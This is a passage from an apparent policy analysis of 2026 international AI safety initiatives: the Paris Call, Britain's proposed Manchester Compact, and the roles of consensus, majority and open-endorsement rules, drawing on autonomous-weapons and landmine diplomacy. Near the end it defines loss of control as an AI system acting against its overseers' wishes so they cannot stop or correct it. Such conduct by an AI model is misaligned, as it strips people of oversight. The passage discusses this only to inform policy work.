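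The companies' involvement was new. Seven sent executives to the meeting and ten signed, so reports differ on how many took part. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), a Turkish report that relays information from the Canadian prime minister's office, lists Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-governmental bodies also signed: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri.

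Of the companies that signed, only Anthropic and OpenAI are clearly at the frontier. They are also the only companies that signed both this text and the White House accord of September. Microsoft signed in Paris but stayed out of the accord. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign this text, and neither did any Chinese company. The smaller signatories include Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana from Japan and Synthesia from Britain, but none of those four governments signed. A company's signature is therefore weak evidence of its government's position.

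According to the Élysée, the declaration was the first to gather commitments from AI companies for a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. That description is generous, since sixteen companies, including Google and Meta, had already made joint safety commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The declaration does seem unusual in that companies and governments each accept their own list of tasks in a single document.

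These tasks are more specific than anything in the September call. Developers of advanced models undertake, in ABC Color's account, to:

- inform the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks;
- make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate those systems;
- set up mechanisms to interrupt a system's operation;
- strengthen their internal oversight.

Governments plan to open secure, confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of reprisal. They also commit to clarifying who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. This partly addresses AlgorithmWatch's complaint, although clarifying liability falls well short of imposing fines.

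The signatories also make joint promises. Governments, developers and researchers are to build a common framework for evaluating and managing risk, drawing on an existing international network of government testing bodies. The evaluations are to focus particularly on loss of control and on malicious use in the cyber, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical domains. The signatories will also strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents. They will study a specific mechanism for international cooperation instead of the new institution that the September signatories wanted the UN to explore.

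The easiest promise to check is the one to publish evaluation results. Signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository, where anyone could see whether a developer's latest model had an entry. A middle power without its own testing body would gain most from this, since it could compare models without running them.

The word "non-sensitive" limits the repository's value. A result showing that a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid is sensitive almost by definition, and foreign governments need those results most. The repository could contain every non-sensitive result and still omit the worst findings. The signatories would need a second, confidential channel for sensitive results, with rules on which governments may see them. The published account of the Paris Call includes a general promise to share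 information better, but no right for governments to see sensitive results.

Shutdown mechanisms are harder to check. A developer can show an inspector a switch, but the inspector also needs to know that it works on every copy of the model, including copies that customers run on their own machines. Mistral and Black Forest Labs release some of their models for anyone to download, and they cannot stop those copies from running. A commitment to maintain a shutdown mechanism makes sense for a system that a company runs in its own data centres, but even then an outsider would want to watch a shutdown drill.

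Access for evaluators depends partly on the US government, which did not sign. If it repeated its June order against foreign access, Anthropic or OpenAI might have to turn away a French or Canadian evaluator whom the company had promised in Paris to admit.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the following day that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration lacks enforcement power. The article also points out that the text sets no shared risk limits, meaning no level of danger at which every signatory would have to delay or withdraw a model. Two developers could therefore publish the same alarming test result and both keep their word, even if one released its model and the other held back. Neither the Élysée nor the companies seem to have answered CeSIA in public.

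The criticism is fair on enforcement. According to Libnanews, the Élysée's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. But the Paris Call allows a weaker kind of pressure that the September call does not, because named companies have promised specific acts. A journalist or a minister can ask OpenAI in a year where its entries in the repository are, but without a deadline the company can always reply that the work is under way.

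### The Manchester Compact

Britain had stayed off the September list, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. The G20 brings together the largest economies, including the United States and China. Burnham joined the Paris meeting by video and offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute, but again did not sign.

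On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior members of parliament who question the prime minister, that he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. After talking to the AI Security Institute and to heads of AI companies, he gave a more dramatic reason than any in the earlier texts, saying that the world might be nearing a point where AI development needs little or no human involvement and systems improve themselves in ways people cannot fully understand or control. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and he asked the Institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks.

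The British Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), lists four "guardrails" for the compact. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second is that developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly. The third is that independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks. The fourth is that the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

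Only the second and third guardrails could become verifiable commitments without major changes. They largely overlap with the first two demands of the September call. The first guardrail describes a result that developers do not yet know how to guarantee, so a government could not honestly promise it. A government could promise instead that developers will monitor their systems and keep the ability to stop them. The fourth is a hope about public opinion, which an inspector could not check for breaches.

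The proposal also doesn't define the "line in the sand" that Burnham spoke of drawing before AI can build itself. A developer could automate nearly all of its research, tell the government so, let experts look at its risk management, and still comply with all four guardrails. An effective limit would need a measurable threshold, such as a share of research work done without human review, and a statement of what a developer must do on reaching it. The September call does mention capability thresholds but doesn't define them.

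Some of this detail may come before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. Burnham promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion by then, and these will probably reveal more about the compact than the speech did. Other governments will have specific terms to accept, amend or refuse if the standards set out which tests a developer must run, how soon it must report an incident and to whom. If the standards only restate the guardrails at greater length, the compact is on course to become another declaration.

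The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give organisations 24 hours to report a serious attack and raise the fines for breaking the rules, according to the Prime Minister's Office. It would cover essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. The guardrail on incidents sets no deadline and states only that developers should be "quick to report". Britain may not want to open a negotiation with a number that Washington would reject, but it could propose the bill's 24 hours when the talks turn to detail.

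For now, Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and responsible and has offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation. He is also opening the Institute's expertise to other countries. Neither offer depends on a G20 agreement. A company that accepts the Institute's help would get a government-backed evaluator, which would partly settle who counts as qualified, something the September call and the Paris Call both leave vague. The evaluation would remain voluntary, and British officials would see the results before officials in countries such as Kenya or Norway.

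The compact differs from the other two texts mainly in its forum. Finland, Norway and France published documents that any willing government could sign, and neither frontier state signed. The G20 includes both, but it works by consensus, so either can block or weaken the compact. Burnham will start with some allies there, since five of the first 20 countries behind the September call are G20 members (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) and the European Union also has a seat.

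### From texts to institutions

Independent evaluation and incident reporting are the only demands that appear in all three texts. The more ambitious demands are less consistent. The institution in the September call became a mechanism for study in the Paris Call and is missing from Burnham's guardrails, while whistleblower channels and liability appear only in the Paris Call. These differences may reflect emphasis more than a retreat, since Britain has yet to publish any draft. But a government trying to predict what a wider agreement might contain should start with the two shared demands.

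Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits, according to Reporter.gr. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board has no founding treaty and cannot impose penalties. Its members, which include finance ministries, central banks and regulators, agree on standards, apply them at home and review one another's progress. If Carney has this model in mind, a technology stability board could begin work without a treaty, but it would depend on national regulators with the power to make companies comply. Few governments have such a regulator for frontier AI, and the United States, where it would matter most, relies on a voluntary accord.

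The sponsors have also kept talking to each other. Norway, which helped write the September call, and Britain, the next chair of the G20, issued a joint statement on 12 November, three days after the Paris meeting. Norway's 2027 programme for Nordic-Baltic cooperation offers another channel for talks. All the Nordic and Baltic states except Sweden and Lithuania were on the first September list, six of the eight.

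The next AI summit in the series that included the New Delhi meeting is due in Geneva in June 2027, and the British timetable for the compact runs to November of that year. Governments could use the Geneva summit to find out in advance which parts of the standards the United States and China are willing to discuss. The summit could also weaken the effort, because a broad declaration in June would let reluctant governments claim in November that they had already dealt with AI.

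### The American and Chinese responses

The American response began before the September call appeared. On 19 September President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post. Three days later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any globalist scheme for controlling AI. On 23 September Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, acknowledged that the technology was advancing fast but said this was no reason to halt it or constrain it with new structures of global governance, according to Reporter.gr. Støre complained that all he heard from Trump was that only beating China mattered.

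Trump and Kratsios objected to global control, the third demand of the September call. They were less obviously hostile to the first demand. Within a week of Kratsios's speech, Trump had signed the White House accord, which provides for outside auditors. The Americans and the September signatories therefore agree that outsiders should examine the most advanced systems, but disagree about whether foreigners should have any say in who examines them, what the standard is and who reads the report.

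Bessent's presence in Paris suggests the same. The American government sent a cabinet member to a meeting on international evaluation and incident reporting, but did not sign the resulting text. It is hard to know how much weight to give his attendance, because he also leads the AI talks with China and so had reason to go whatever Washington thought of the text. As of 30 November 2026, there was no sign that the United States had accepted any of the three requests.

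China's position is less clear. It signed neither the September call nor the Paris Call, and seems not to have commented publicly on either. This silence does not amount to opposition, since China endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February and President Xi told Trump on 19 November that AI should always remain under human control. Xi's statement is close to the central sentence of the September call. But China has not accepted the specific acts that the middle powers want, and no Chinese developer has promised them either.

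Reporter.gr notes that many analysts argue a global standard-setter would have little effect without American and Chinese support, and that the governments pressing hardest mostly consume AI rather than produce it. This is the most serious objection to all three initiatives, but some producers also want international rules. Altman told the UN in September that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei suggested that the Security Council work on an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and on evaluation systems to track AI's progress worldwide. Both men's companies then signed in Paris.

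Middle powers can now obtain promises from some American companies without the US government's involvement. This approach covers only companies that choose to sign, and it does not yet cover China. An agreement covering every frontier developer would still need both the American and Chinese governments. Of the three initiatives, only the Manchester Compact is meant for a forum in which both sit.

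The table sets out the three texts as they stood on 30 November 2026.

| Question | September call (21 September) | Paris Call (9 November) | Manchester Compact (proposed 30 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody. It addresses companies, governments and UN members. | Six governments and ten companies, by voluntary promise. Google, Meta, the United States and China have not signed. | Nobody yet. It would cover G20 members if they agreed. |
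| What act could an outsider observe? | Independent evaluation before release; shared incident reports. An institution is only to be explored. | Entries in a public repository; published risks; access for evaluators; shutdown mechanisms. | Quick incident reports and expert checks, with details to come in the promised standards. |
| Who may check? | "Qualified evaluators", whom nobody is named to choose. | Qualified independent experts; the public, for non-sensitive results. | Independent experts. Britain offers its AI Security Institute. |
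| What follows a breach? | Nothing stated. | No sanctions or timetable announced; public embarrassment for named signatories. | Nothing stated. |

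## How decision rules inside a group shape its demands

Finland and Norway could publish their September call quickly because only the leaders who signed it had to approve it. Britain can't do the same at the G20, where any member can object to a Manchester Compact. How a group agrees on a text affects how much the text demands, how many governments support it and whether reluctant governments have to comply.

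Under a consensus rule, a group acts only if no member objects. Under a qualified majority rule, it can act once a set share of its members agrees, usually well over half, and the decision may bind members that voted against it. With open endorsement, sponsors publish a text and each state decides whether to sign. A refusal means one fewer signature but doesn't stop other states from signing.

### Seven states and an inspection clause

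Suppose seven states are negotiating how closely outside inspectors may examine AI companies. They measure the depth of inspection on a ten-point scale, where 1 might mean reading a company's published reports and 10 might mean permanent access to models still in training. Each state accepts any depth up to its own limit, and the limits are 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Assume the sponsors always propose the deepest inspection that can pass.

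In a group of seven states, each with a limit on how deep a commitment it will accept, consensus yields a depth of 2, because the most reluctant state would object to anything more. If five votes are enough, the group can go to 5, which every state except the two with limits of 2 and 3 would accept. A text at depth 7 that any state may choose to sign gets three signatures, from the states with limits of 7, 8 and 9.

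| Depth of inspection in the text | States that would accept it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 |

The best result depends on where the AI companies are. If they are spread evenly, three states at depth 7 may be worth more than seven at depth 2. If they are all in the state with the limit of 2, the open text gives inspectors nothing to inspect, and only the shallow consensus text covers any laboratories.

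A five-of-seven majority vote works as a compromise only if the two outvoted states have to comply. They must under European Union law, but not in most international bodies, where such a vote has about the same effect as an open text signed by five states.

The example also treats the limits as fixed, but diplomats spend much of their time trying to move them. A reluctant state may accept a depth of 4 in return for money or a concession on something else. It may also claim a limit of 2 when its real limit is 4, since a state can gain from exaggerating under consensus. This bluff is riskier under majority voting, because a state that holds out too long can lose both the vote and its influence over the wording. That is one reason EU ministers usually settle without opposing votes, even on matters where they could outvote each other.

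Consensus also gets harder as a group grows. If each member independently accepts a text with probability 0.95, all 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) would agree 57% of the time, and all 27 members of the European Union would agree 25% of the time. If ASEAN allowed up to two members to refuse, the chance of a decision would rise from 57% to 98%.

Governments do not decide independently, because they respond to the same incidents, depend on the same allies and watch what their neighbours do. If all 11 members always made the same decision, they would reach consensus 95% of the time, as often as any one member agrees. If no two members ever refused at the same time, they would reach it 45% of the time. So we can't infer much about how often the group will reach consensus from each member's 95% rate unless we also know how their decisions are related.

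Influence can also make agreement harder. A government that knows it is the last holdout can demand more in return for its consent, which gives it a reason to refuse when the others are close to agreeing. Sponsors usually respond by rewriting the text until the objector is satisfied, so a consensus rule tends to produce a weak text more often than no text.

### When tied hands help

A negotiator who cannot make concessions sometimes gets a better deal than one who can. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*). In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and $15,000 to anyone else, so any price in between would leave both the buyer and the seller better off. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. A seller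 who learns of the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

The bet works only if the seller hears about it in time, has not already made a similar commitment, and wants to sell. If both sides commit to incompatible prices, there is no sale.

The political scientist Robert Putnam applied similar reasoning to governments in "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988). He described negotiation as a two-level game, in which a government bargains both with foreigners and with the people at home who must approve the result. He called the set of deals they would approve the "win-set". A small win-set can be an advantage, because a negotiator can truthfully tell foreigners that parliament would reject anything more generous. But an agreement is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap, so a smaller one also raises the risk of no deal. A coalition adds another level. Norway's negotiator, for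 example, would need the consent of the other member countries as well as of politicians in Oslo before making a deal with Washington.

In "What Single Voice?" (2000), a study of trade negotiations between the European Union and the United States, the political scientist Sophie Meunier found that unanimity helped the Europeans when they were defending existing arrangements and hurt them when they wanted change. In the world trade talks of 1986 to 1993, the United States wanted deep cuts in European farm support. Governments with a veto, above all France, left the European negotiators little room to concede, and the eventual cuts were much smaller than the Americans had first sought. In talks on public procurement, the Europeans wanted the Americans to open their government contracts to foreign bidders. Majority voting helped there because the European negotiators could demand more than the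 least willing member would support.

On frontier AI, middle powers are mostly in the weaker of these positions. Within the rules their own governments set, developers largely decide what to test, whom to admit and whom to tell about an accident. Middle powers want to change this. If one of them vetoes a joint demand for independent evaluation, the existing arrangement continues, which suits any government or company that doesn't want evaluators.

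Committing publicly to a minimum demand would not help a coalition either. Schelling's buyer could hold the seller to a low price because the seller preferred that price to no sale. A coalition could announce that its parliaments will accept nothing less than full access for evaluators, but this would put pressure on Washington only if Washington preferred an agreement on those terms to no agreement. As of November 2026, there is little sign that it does.

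Middle powers are in the stronger position when the United States wants something from them. If Washington pressed the European Union to repeal its AI Act, the Union's law on AI systems sold in its market, repeal would need a proposal from the European Commission, a qualified majority of governments and the consent of the European Parliament. European negotiators could truthfully cite these hurdles.

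Delay may do more harm in AI negotiations than in the trade negotiations Meunier studied. A tariff changes little while diplomats argue about it, but AI models keep improving. A coalition that needs two more years to satisfy its last member may end up with a text written for systems that no longer matter. Her evidence also comes from a small number of negotiations in which Europe had a large market to offer, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect of decision rules than to its size.

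### The European Union, ASEAN and MIKTA

The European Union normally decides foreign policy by unanimity, though a member can abstain and let the others go ahead. Most laws for the single market need only a qualified majority of 55% of the member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the Union's population. Ministers approved the AI Act under this rule. The Union can therefore impose duties on an American developer that sells in Europe even if several members object, while a single member can stop a joint diplomatic statement about the same developer.

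In June 2017, Greece used the EU's unanimity rule to block a statement at the UN Human Rights Council criticising China's human rights record. A Chinese state company had bought a majority stake in the port of Piraeus the year before. Greek officials said the criticism was unproductive, but the episode shows that an outside power might obtain a veto through good relations with only one of the 27 governments.

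The September call avoided this problem. The President of the Republic of Finland listed national leaders from eight EU members (Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain). The list also included the president of the European Commission, whose signature cannot commit the other 19 governments. France, Italy and Poland were not on the first list. Nobody seems to have sought agreement from all 27, so there is no evidence that any would have refused. But seeking it would have meant asking 19 more governments in the week when leaders were already travelling to New York.

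ASEAN has a similar rule but lacks the Union's alternative of majority voting. Its charter bases decisions on consultation and consensus, and lets the leaders decide what to do when consensus fails. Some members can move ahead of the rest on economic commitments, but only if all members agree. In July 2012, ASEAN's foreign ministers ended their annual meeting without a joint communiqué for the first time in 45 years, because Cambodia, the chair, would not accept the wording that the Philippines and Vietnam wanted on the South China Sea.

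Singapore was the only one of ASEAN's 11 members to sign the September call at its launch. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that governments must keep looking for practical ways to "bring more countries along", according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Because countries could endorse the call individually, Singapore could sign without first getting the other ten to agree. Their absence is weak evidence that they opposed the call, since some may not have been invited or had time to study the text. The 11 also work together through ASEAN's AI safety network, which is politically easier for them than making a public demand of Washington and Beijing.

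MIKTA is an informal group of the foreign ministers of five middle powers: Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Türkiye and Australia. Formed in 2013, it has a rotating chair and no permanent secretariat, and it can issue a joint statement only on what all five accept. Only Australia and Türkiye were on the first September list, so even a group this small would have struggled to issue the call as its own, at least at that speed.

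MIKTA's five members also differ on military AI. Mexico was among the governments pressing for negotiations on autonomous weapons in November 2026, whereas Türkiye abstained from a 2024 UN General Assembly vote on them (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The members came together because they had similar weight in the world, and they don't necessarily want the same things. A coalition on frontier AI would do better to start with the demand and see who supports it.

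### The G20 and the frontier states' veto

The G20 has no charter and holds no votes. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and their leaders issue texts that all of them can accept. In ASEAN or the European Union, the government that blocks a demand on frontier AI is one of those that would be making it, but in the G20, the governments that would have to meet the demand can also block it. The G20 is like the seven-state example if the state with the limit of 2 had all the laboratories.

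G20 members have worked around a member's objections before. At Hamburg in 2017, after the United States decided to leave the Paris climate agreement, the leaders recorded the American position separately in their declaration, and the other members called the agreement irreversible. In November 2025, the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and objected to any leaders' declaration. The governments that attended adopted one anyway on the opening day, although Argentina did not endorse it.

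Britain could try the same with the Manchester Compact, but the result would be much less useful than it was on climate. Countries other than the United States produce most greenhouse gas emissions, so their promise still covered most emissions. A compact without the United States and China would cover almost no frontier AI developers.

On the other hand, anything both do accept would reach nearly all of them. The Stockholm Document shows that consensus with both superpowers present can produce real inspections, once the more reluctant one decides to admit inspectors. As chair, Britain can write the first draft and choose when to bring it to leaders. It could also keep a more demanding text in reserve for willing governments to sign separately, though Washington might treat that as a reason to concede less in the main one.

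The chair also influences who attends. The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026, and in November 2025 President Trump announced that South Africa, one of the first signatories of the September call, would not be invited to the Miami summit.

### Consensus in Geneva

Military AI is a better test of decision rules because largely the same governments have dealt with it under all three kinds. They negotiate by consensus in Geneva, vote in New York and have endorsed open texts at a series of summits.

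The Geneva talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, all of which must agree to any new rule. Even if each state independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, there would be only a 28% chance that all of them would accept it.

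At a review conference in December 2021, the members promised only to intensify their discussions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2021) called this a missed opportunity and believed that most states were by then ready to accept limits. In November 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (Human Rights Watch 2024), but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The experts finished in September 2026, and the Dutch foreign minister announced that all 128 countries had agreed on a text, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. It was still unclear whether the text would become law.

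The next review conference, in November 2026, was supposed to settle the direction of the talks. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that Brazil had already called for binding rules on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria on behalf of the African countries. The United States wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while the Red Cross and campaign groups wanted to finish within a year. China said it favoured a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", which let it avoid joining either side. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

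The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. A group of experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The two-year deadline is closer to the one year that campaigners wanted than to Washington's five, but the members again postponed deciding whether the instrument would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

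Russia also showed how a government can use a consensus rule to obstruct a conference without rejecting the main proposal outright. Before the conference it started a fight over procedure, which Excélsior described as an attempt to stop the European Union from condemning the war in Ukraine there. Its objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and negotiators then spent hours of the last night arguing over a handful of words. The conference never reviewed how states were applying the existing convention, which disappointed Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief. A coalition that brings frontier AI to a consensus forum should expect to spend some of its time on disputes unrelated to AI.

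Supporters of the Geneva process can point to progress. In 2023 the members would agree only to formulate elements of an instrument, but in 2026 they agreed to draft the instrument itself, with Russia and the United States present. Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible. One diplomat from a country that favoured new laws called it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

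The critics mainly object to the slow pace. Armies are already adding autonomous functions to their weapons, and some reports describe fully autonomous strikes in Ukraine. The critics think five years is too long to get from one review conference's promise of more discussion to another's promise of a draft, even if the draft turns out well. The objection would apply more strongly to frontier AI, where the leading systems change several times a year. It is hard to know whether a faster procedure would have restrained the major military powers, but the Geneva procedure has not restrained them so far.

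### Votes in New York

Each country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and resolutions on subjects like frontier AI pass by majority. No government can veto them, but they are recommendations, so outvoted governments can ignore them.

The Assembly votes first in committee and then as a whole. The figures below show its votes on autonomous weapons in this order: in favour, against, abstentions.

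| Year | Committee vote | Vote of the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 (29 October) | Not yet held at the end of November |

Support was almost as high at the start as it is now, but the wording has changed. The resolution that the committee approved in 2023 stressed the urgency of the problem and requested a report, according to the United Nations. The 2025 text asked the Geneva experts to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations", according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2026 text called for negotiations on an instrument. Over three years, the sponsors made their request firmer without losing many votes, and the Geneva rule would not have let them go that far.

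The United States was not among those voting against or abstaining in 2023 or 2024, but in October 2026 it voted no along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. China abstained. The vote count therefore overstates progress, because the 163 supporters do not include the governments with the most advanced military AI. Three weeks later the Red Cross urged states to act on the 163 states' call, but action in Geneva still required the agreement of the United States and Russia.

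Several governments that signed the September call on frontier AI had earlier abstained in votes on weapons. The United Arab Emirates did so in committee in 2023, and Estonia, Latvia and Türkiye did so in the full Assembly in 2024. A government's support on one AI question therefore doesn't reliably predict its support on the next.

A state's vote may also depend on the language surrounding a demand. In December 2025, the Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and France and Britain voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Yet both countries had promised in a 2022 joint paper with the United States to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They probably objected because the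 text tied this promise to eliminating their arsenals. A broader resolution on military AI passed the same day by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions.

Majority voting can achieve more when a decision requires nothing from the governments that oppose it. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel on AI, and in February 2026 it voted on the panel's 40 experts. The United States objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate, but the vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it in voting against, according to InfoCom's *Ο ΟΗΕ διορίζει σαράντα διεθνείς επιστήμονες για την AI* (2026). The experts can write reports without American permission, but an international inspectorate set up by a similar vote would need that permission to enter a laboratory in California.

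A majority can also form behind someone else's text. On 25 November 2026, another Assembly committee passed a Russian-drafted resolution on governing civilian AI, despite objections from the United States and the European Union. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). (Russian accounts give 42 abstentions.) North Korea and Belarus were among the co-sponsors. The Russian news site Nakanune reported that Brazil, India and China voted in favour. The full Assembly will consider the resolution in December.

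Much of that resolution is unobjectionable, including its statements that the UN should be a place to discuss civilian AI and that AI systems should respect human rights. Europeans have supported similar language in other texts, so the division suggests that governments were voting partly on who would lead the discussion. It also shows a risk for the sponsors of the September call, who want UN members to explore a new institution. If they bring a proposal to the Assembly, Russia or China could try to amend it, and Brazil and India might support the amendments.

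### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) outside the UN. A host government prepares a non-binding text and invites participants to endorse it, so no participant can stop the others from signing.

The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a "call to action" that about 60 countries endorsed, including the United States and China. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts had not invited Russia. The signatories recognised the need for responsible use of military AI and invited further discussion, which left every government free to continue what it was doing.

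At Seoul in September 2024, 61 of the 96 countries present endorsed a "blueprint for action", which was specific enough to include a passage on keeping human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it and China did not. Two months later, President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. So China may have disliked other parts of the blueprint, or preferred to make that promise directly to the United States rather than in a text American allies had drafted.

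Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, endorsed its text, which set out 20 principles. Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. Over three years, the number of frontier states endorsing the summit texts had fallen from two at the first summit to one at the second and none at the third.

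The pattern in the seven-state example, where deeper texts attract fewer signatures, probably partly explains the result at Seoul. It explains A Coruña less well, because the text was still voluntary and signing it would have required little of most governments. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. A change of government in the United States seems to have mattered more than any change in the wording.

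Open endorsement thus gave the sponsors a text each time, but did not protect them from losing the states that mattered most. It also makes such losses easy to miss, because a summit can still end with a signing ceremony and a respectable list of countries. For the September and Paris texts, the names of the absent frontier states and developers are therefore more informative than the total number of signatures.

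### The landmine treaty

After the November 2026 conference in Geneva, some observers and former military officials suggested that supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons should prepare to negotiate elsewhere. In a well-known precedent, members of the same convention tightened the rules on landmines in May 1996 but could not agree to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign one.

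Governments completed the anti-personnel mine treaty in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States joined the talks late and asked for an exception for Korea, a longer transition and permission to keep some mines that protect anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States stayed out. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years and report on their progress every year, and they cannot exempt themselves from individual articles.

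Russia, China, India, Pakistan and the United States, which held the largest stockpiles, never joined the treaty, but it grew to more than 160 members, which have destroyed over 50 million mines. It also seems to have influenced some non-members, since the United States used almost no anti-personnel mines in the following decades. In the seven-state example, the sponsors chose the open text at 7 and later persuaded many of the more reluctant states to sign it.

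After Russia, which is outside the treaty, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland decided that they might need mines to defend their borders and withdrew. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Finland left the treaty, which binds only states that join it, about eight months before it helped launch a call on frontier AI that neither frontier state has signed. An agreement without the largest holders of a weapon can last for decades, but its members may reconsider when one of those holders starts to threaten them.

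This approach also suits frontier AI less well than it suited landmines. Dozens of countries had mines to destroy and minefields to clear, so the treaty saved lives even without the United States or Russia. Very few countries have a frontier developer. If 120 governments banned training models above some capability threshold, nearly all of them would give up something they could not do anyway, and companies in the two frontier states could carry on. The ban would work only if it changed what those companies and their governments consider acceptable. The landmine treaty may have done this to some extent, but it took years, and mines had little commercial value to outweigh the stigma.

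Willing governments can do more about sharing information. In late October 2026, the sponsors of the September call hosted an online leaders' meeting, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*. Wong suggested afterwards that interested countries start with a pilot programme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses, as airlines and their regulators do. Five or six governments could begin without waiting for the other signatories, and they could ask more of each other than the full group would accept. Without the developers' cooperation, most of their reports would come from the ministries, hospitals and banks that use frontier models, and few from the laboratories that train them.

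## Different fears among the members

The governments behind the September call agreed on a text but wanted one for different reasons. A government's threat perception is its judgement of which dangers are serious, how likely they are and who causes them. In 2025 and 2026, leaders repeatedly raised five fears about AI, each requiring a different promise: losing human control of it, its misuse in cyber or biological attacks, its use by armed forces, dependence on a foreign supplier, and exclusion from its benefits.

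Most leaders have several of these fears. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he worried about AI-assisted biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents and lethal attacks by autonomous systems, according to Infocom. The call he sponsored does not mention biological weapons or armed forces, and its closest reference to military issues is a sentence requiring AI to follow international law.

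### Losing control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Finland and Norway put this fear first. In his press release accompanying the call, Finnish President Stubb said people should be in the driver's seat. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, went further than the text he had signed, saying that development of the most advanced models must go at a pace that lets people keep control of them.

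To answer this fear, a developer would have to promise to test for loss of control during training as well as before release, and to pause at a defined capability threshold until outsiders had checked its safeguards. Incident reports help less, because they arrive after control has failed.

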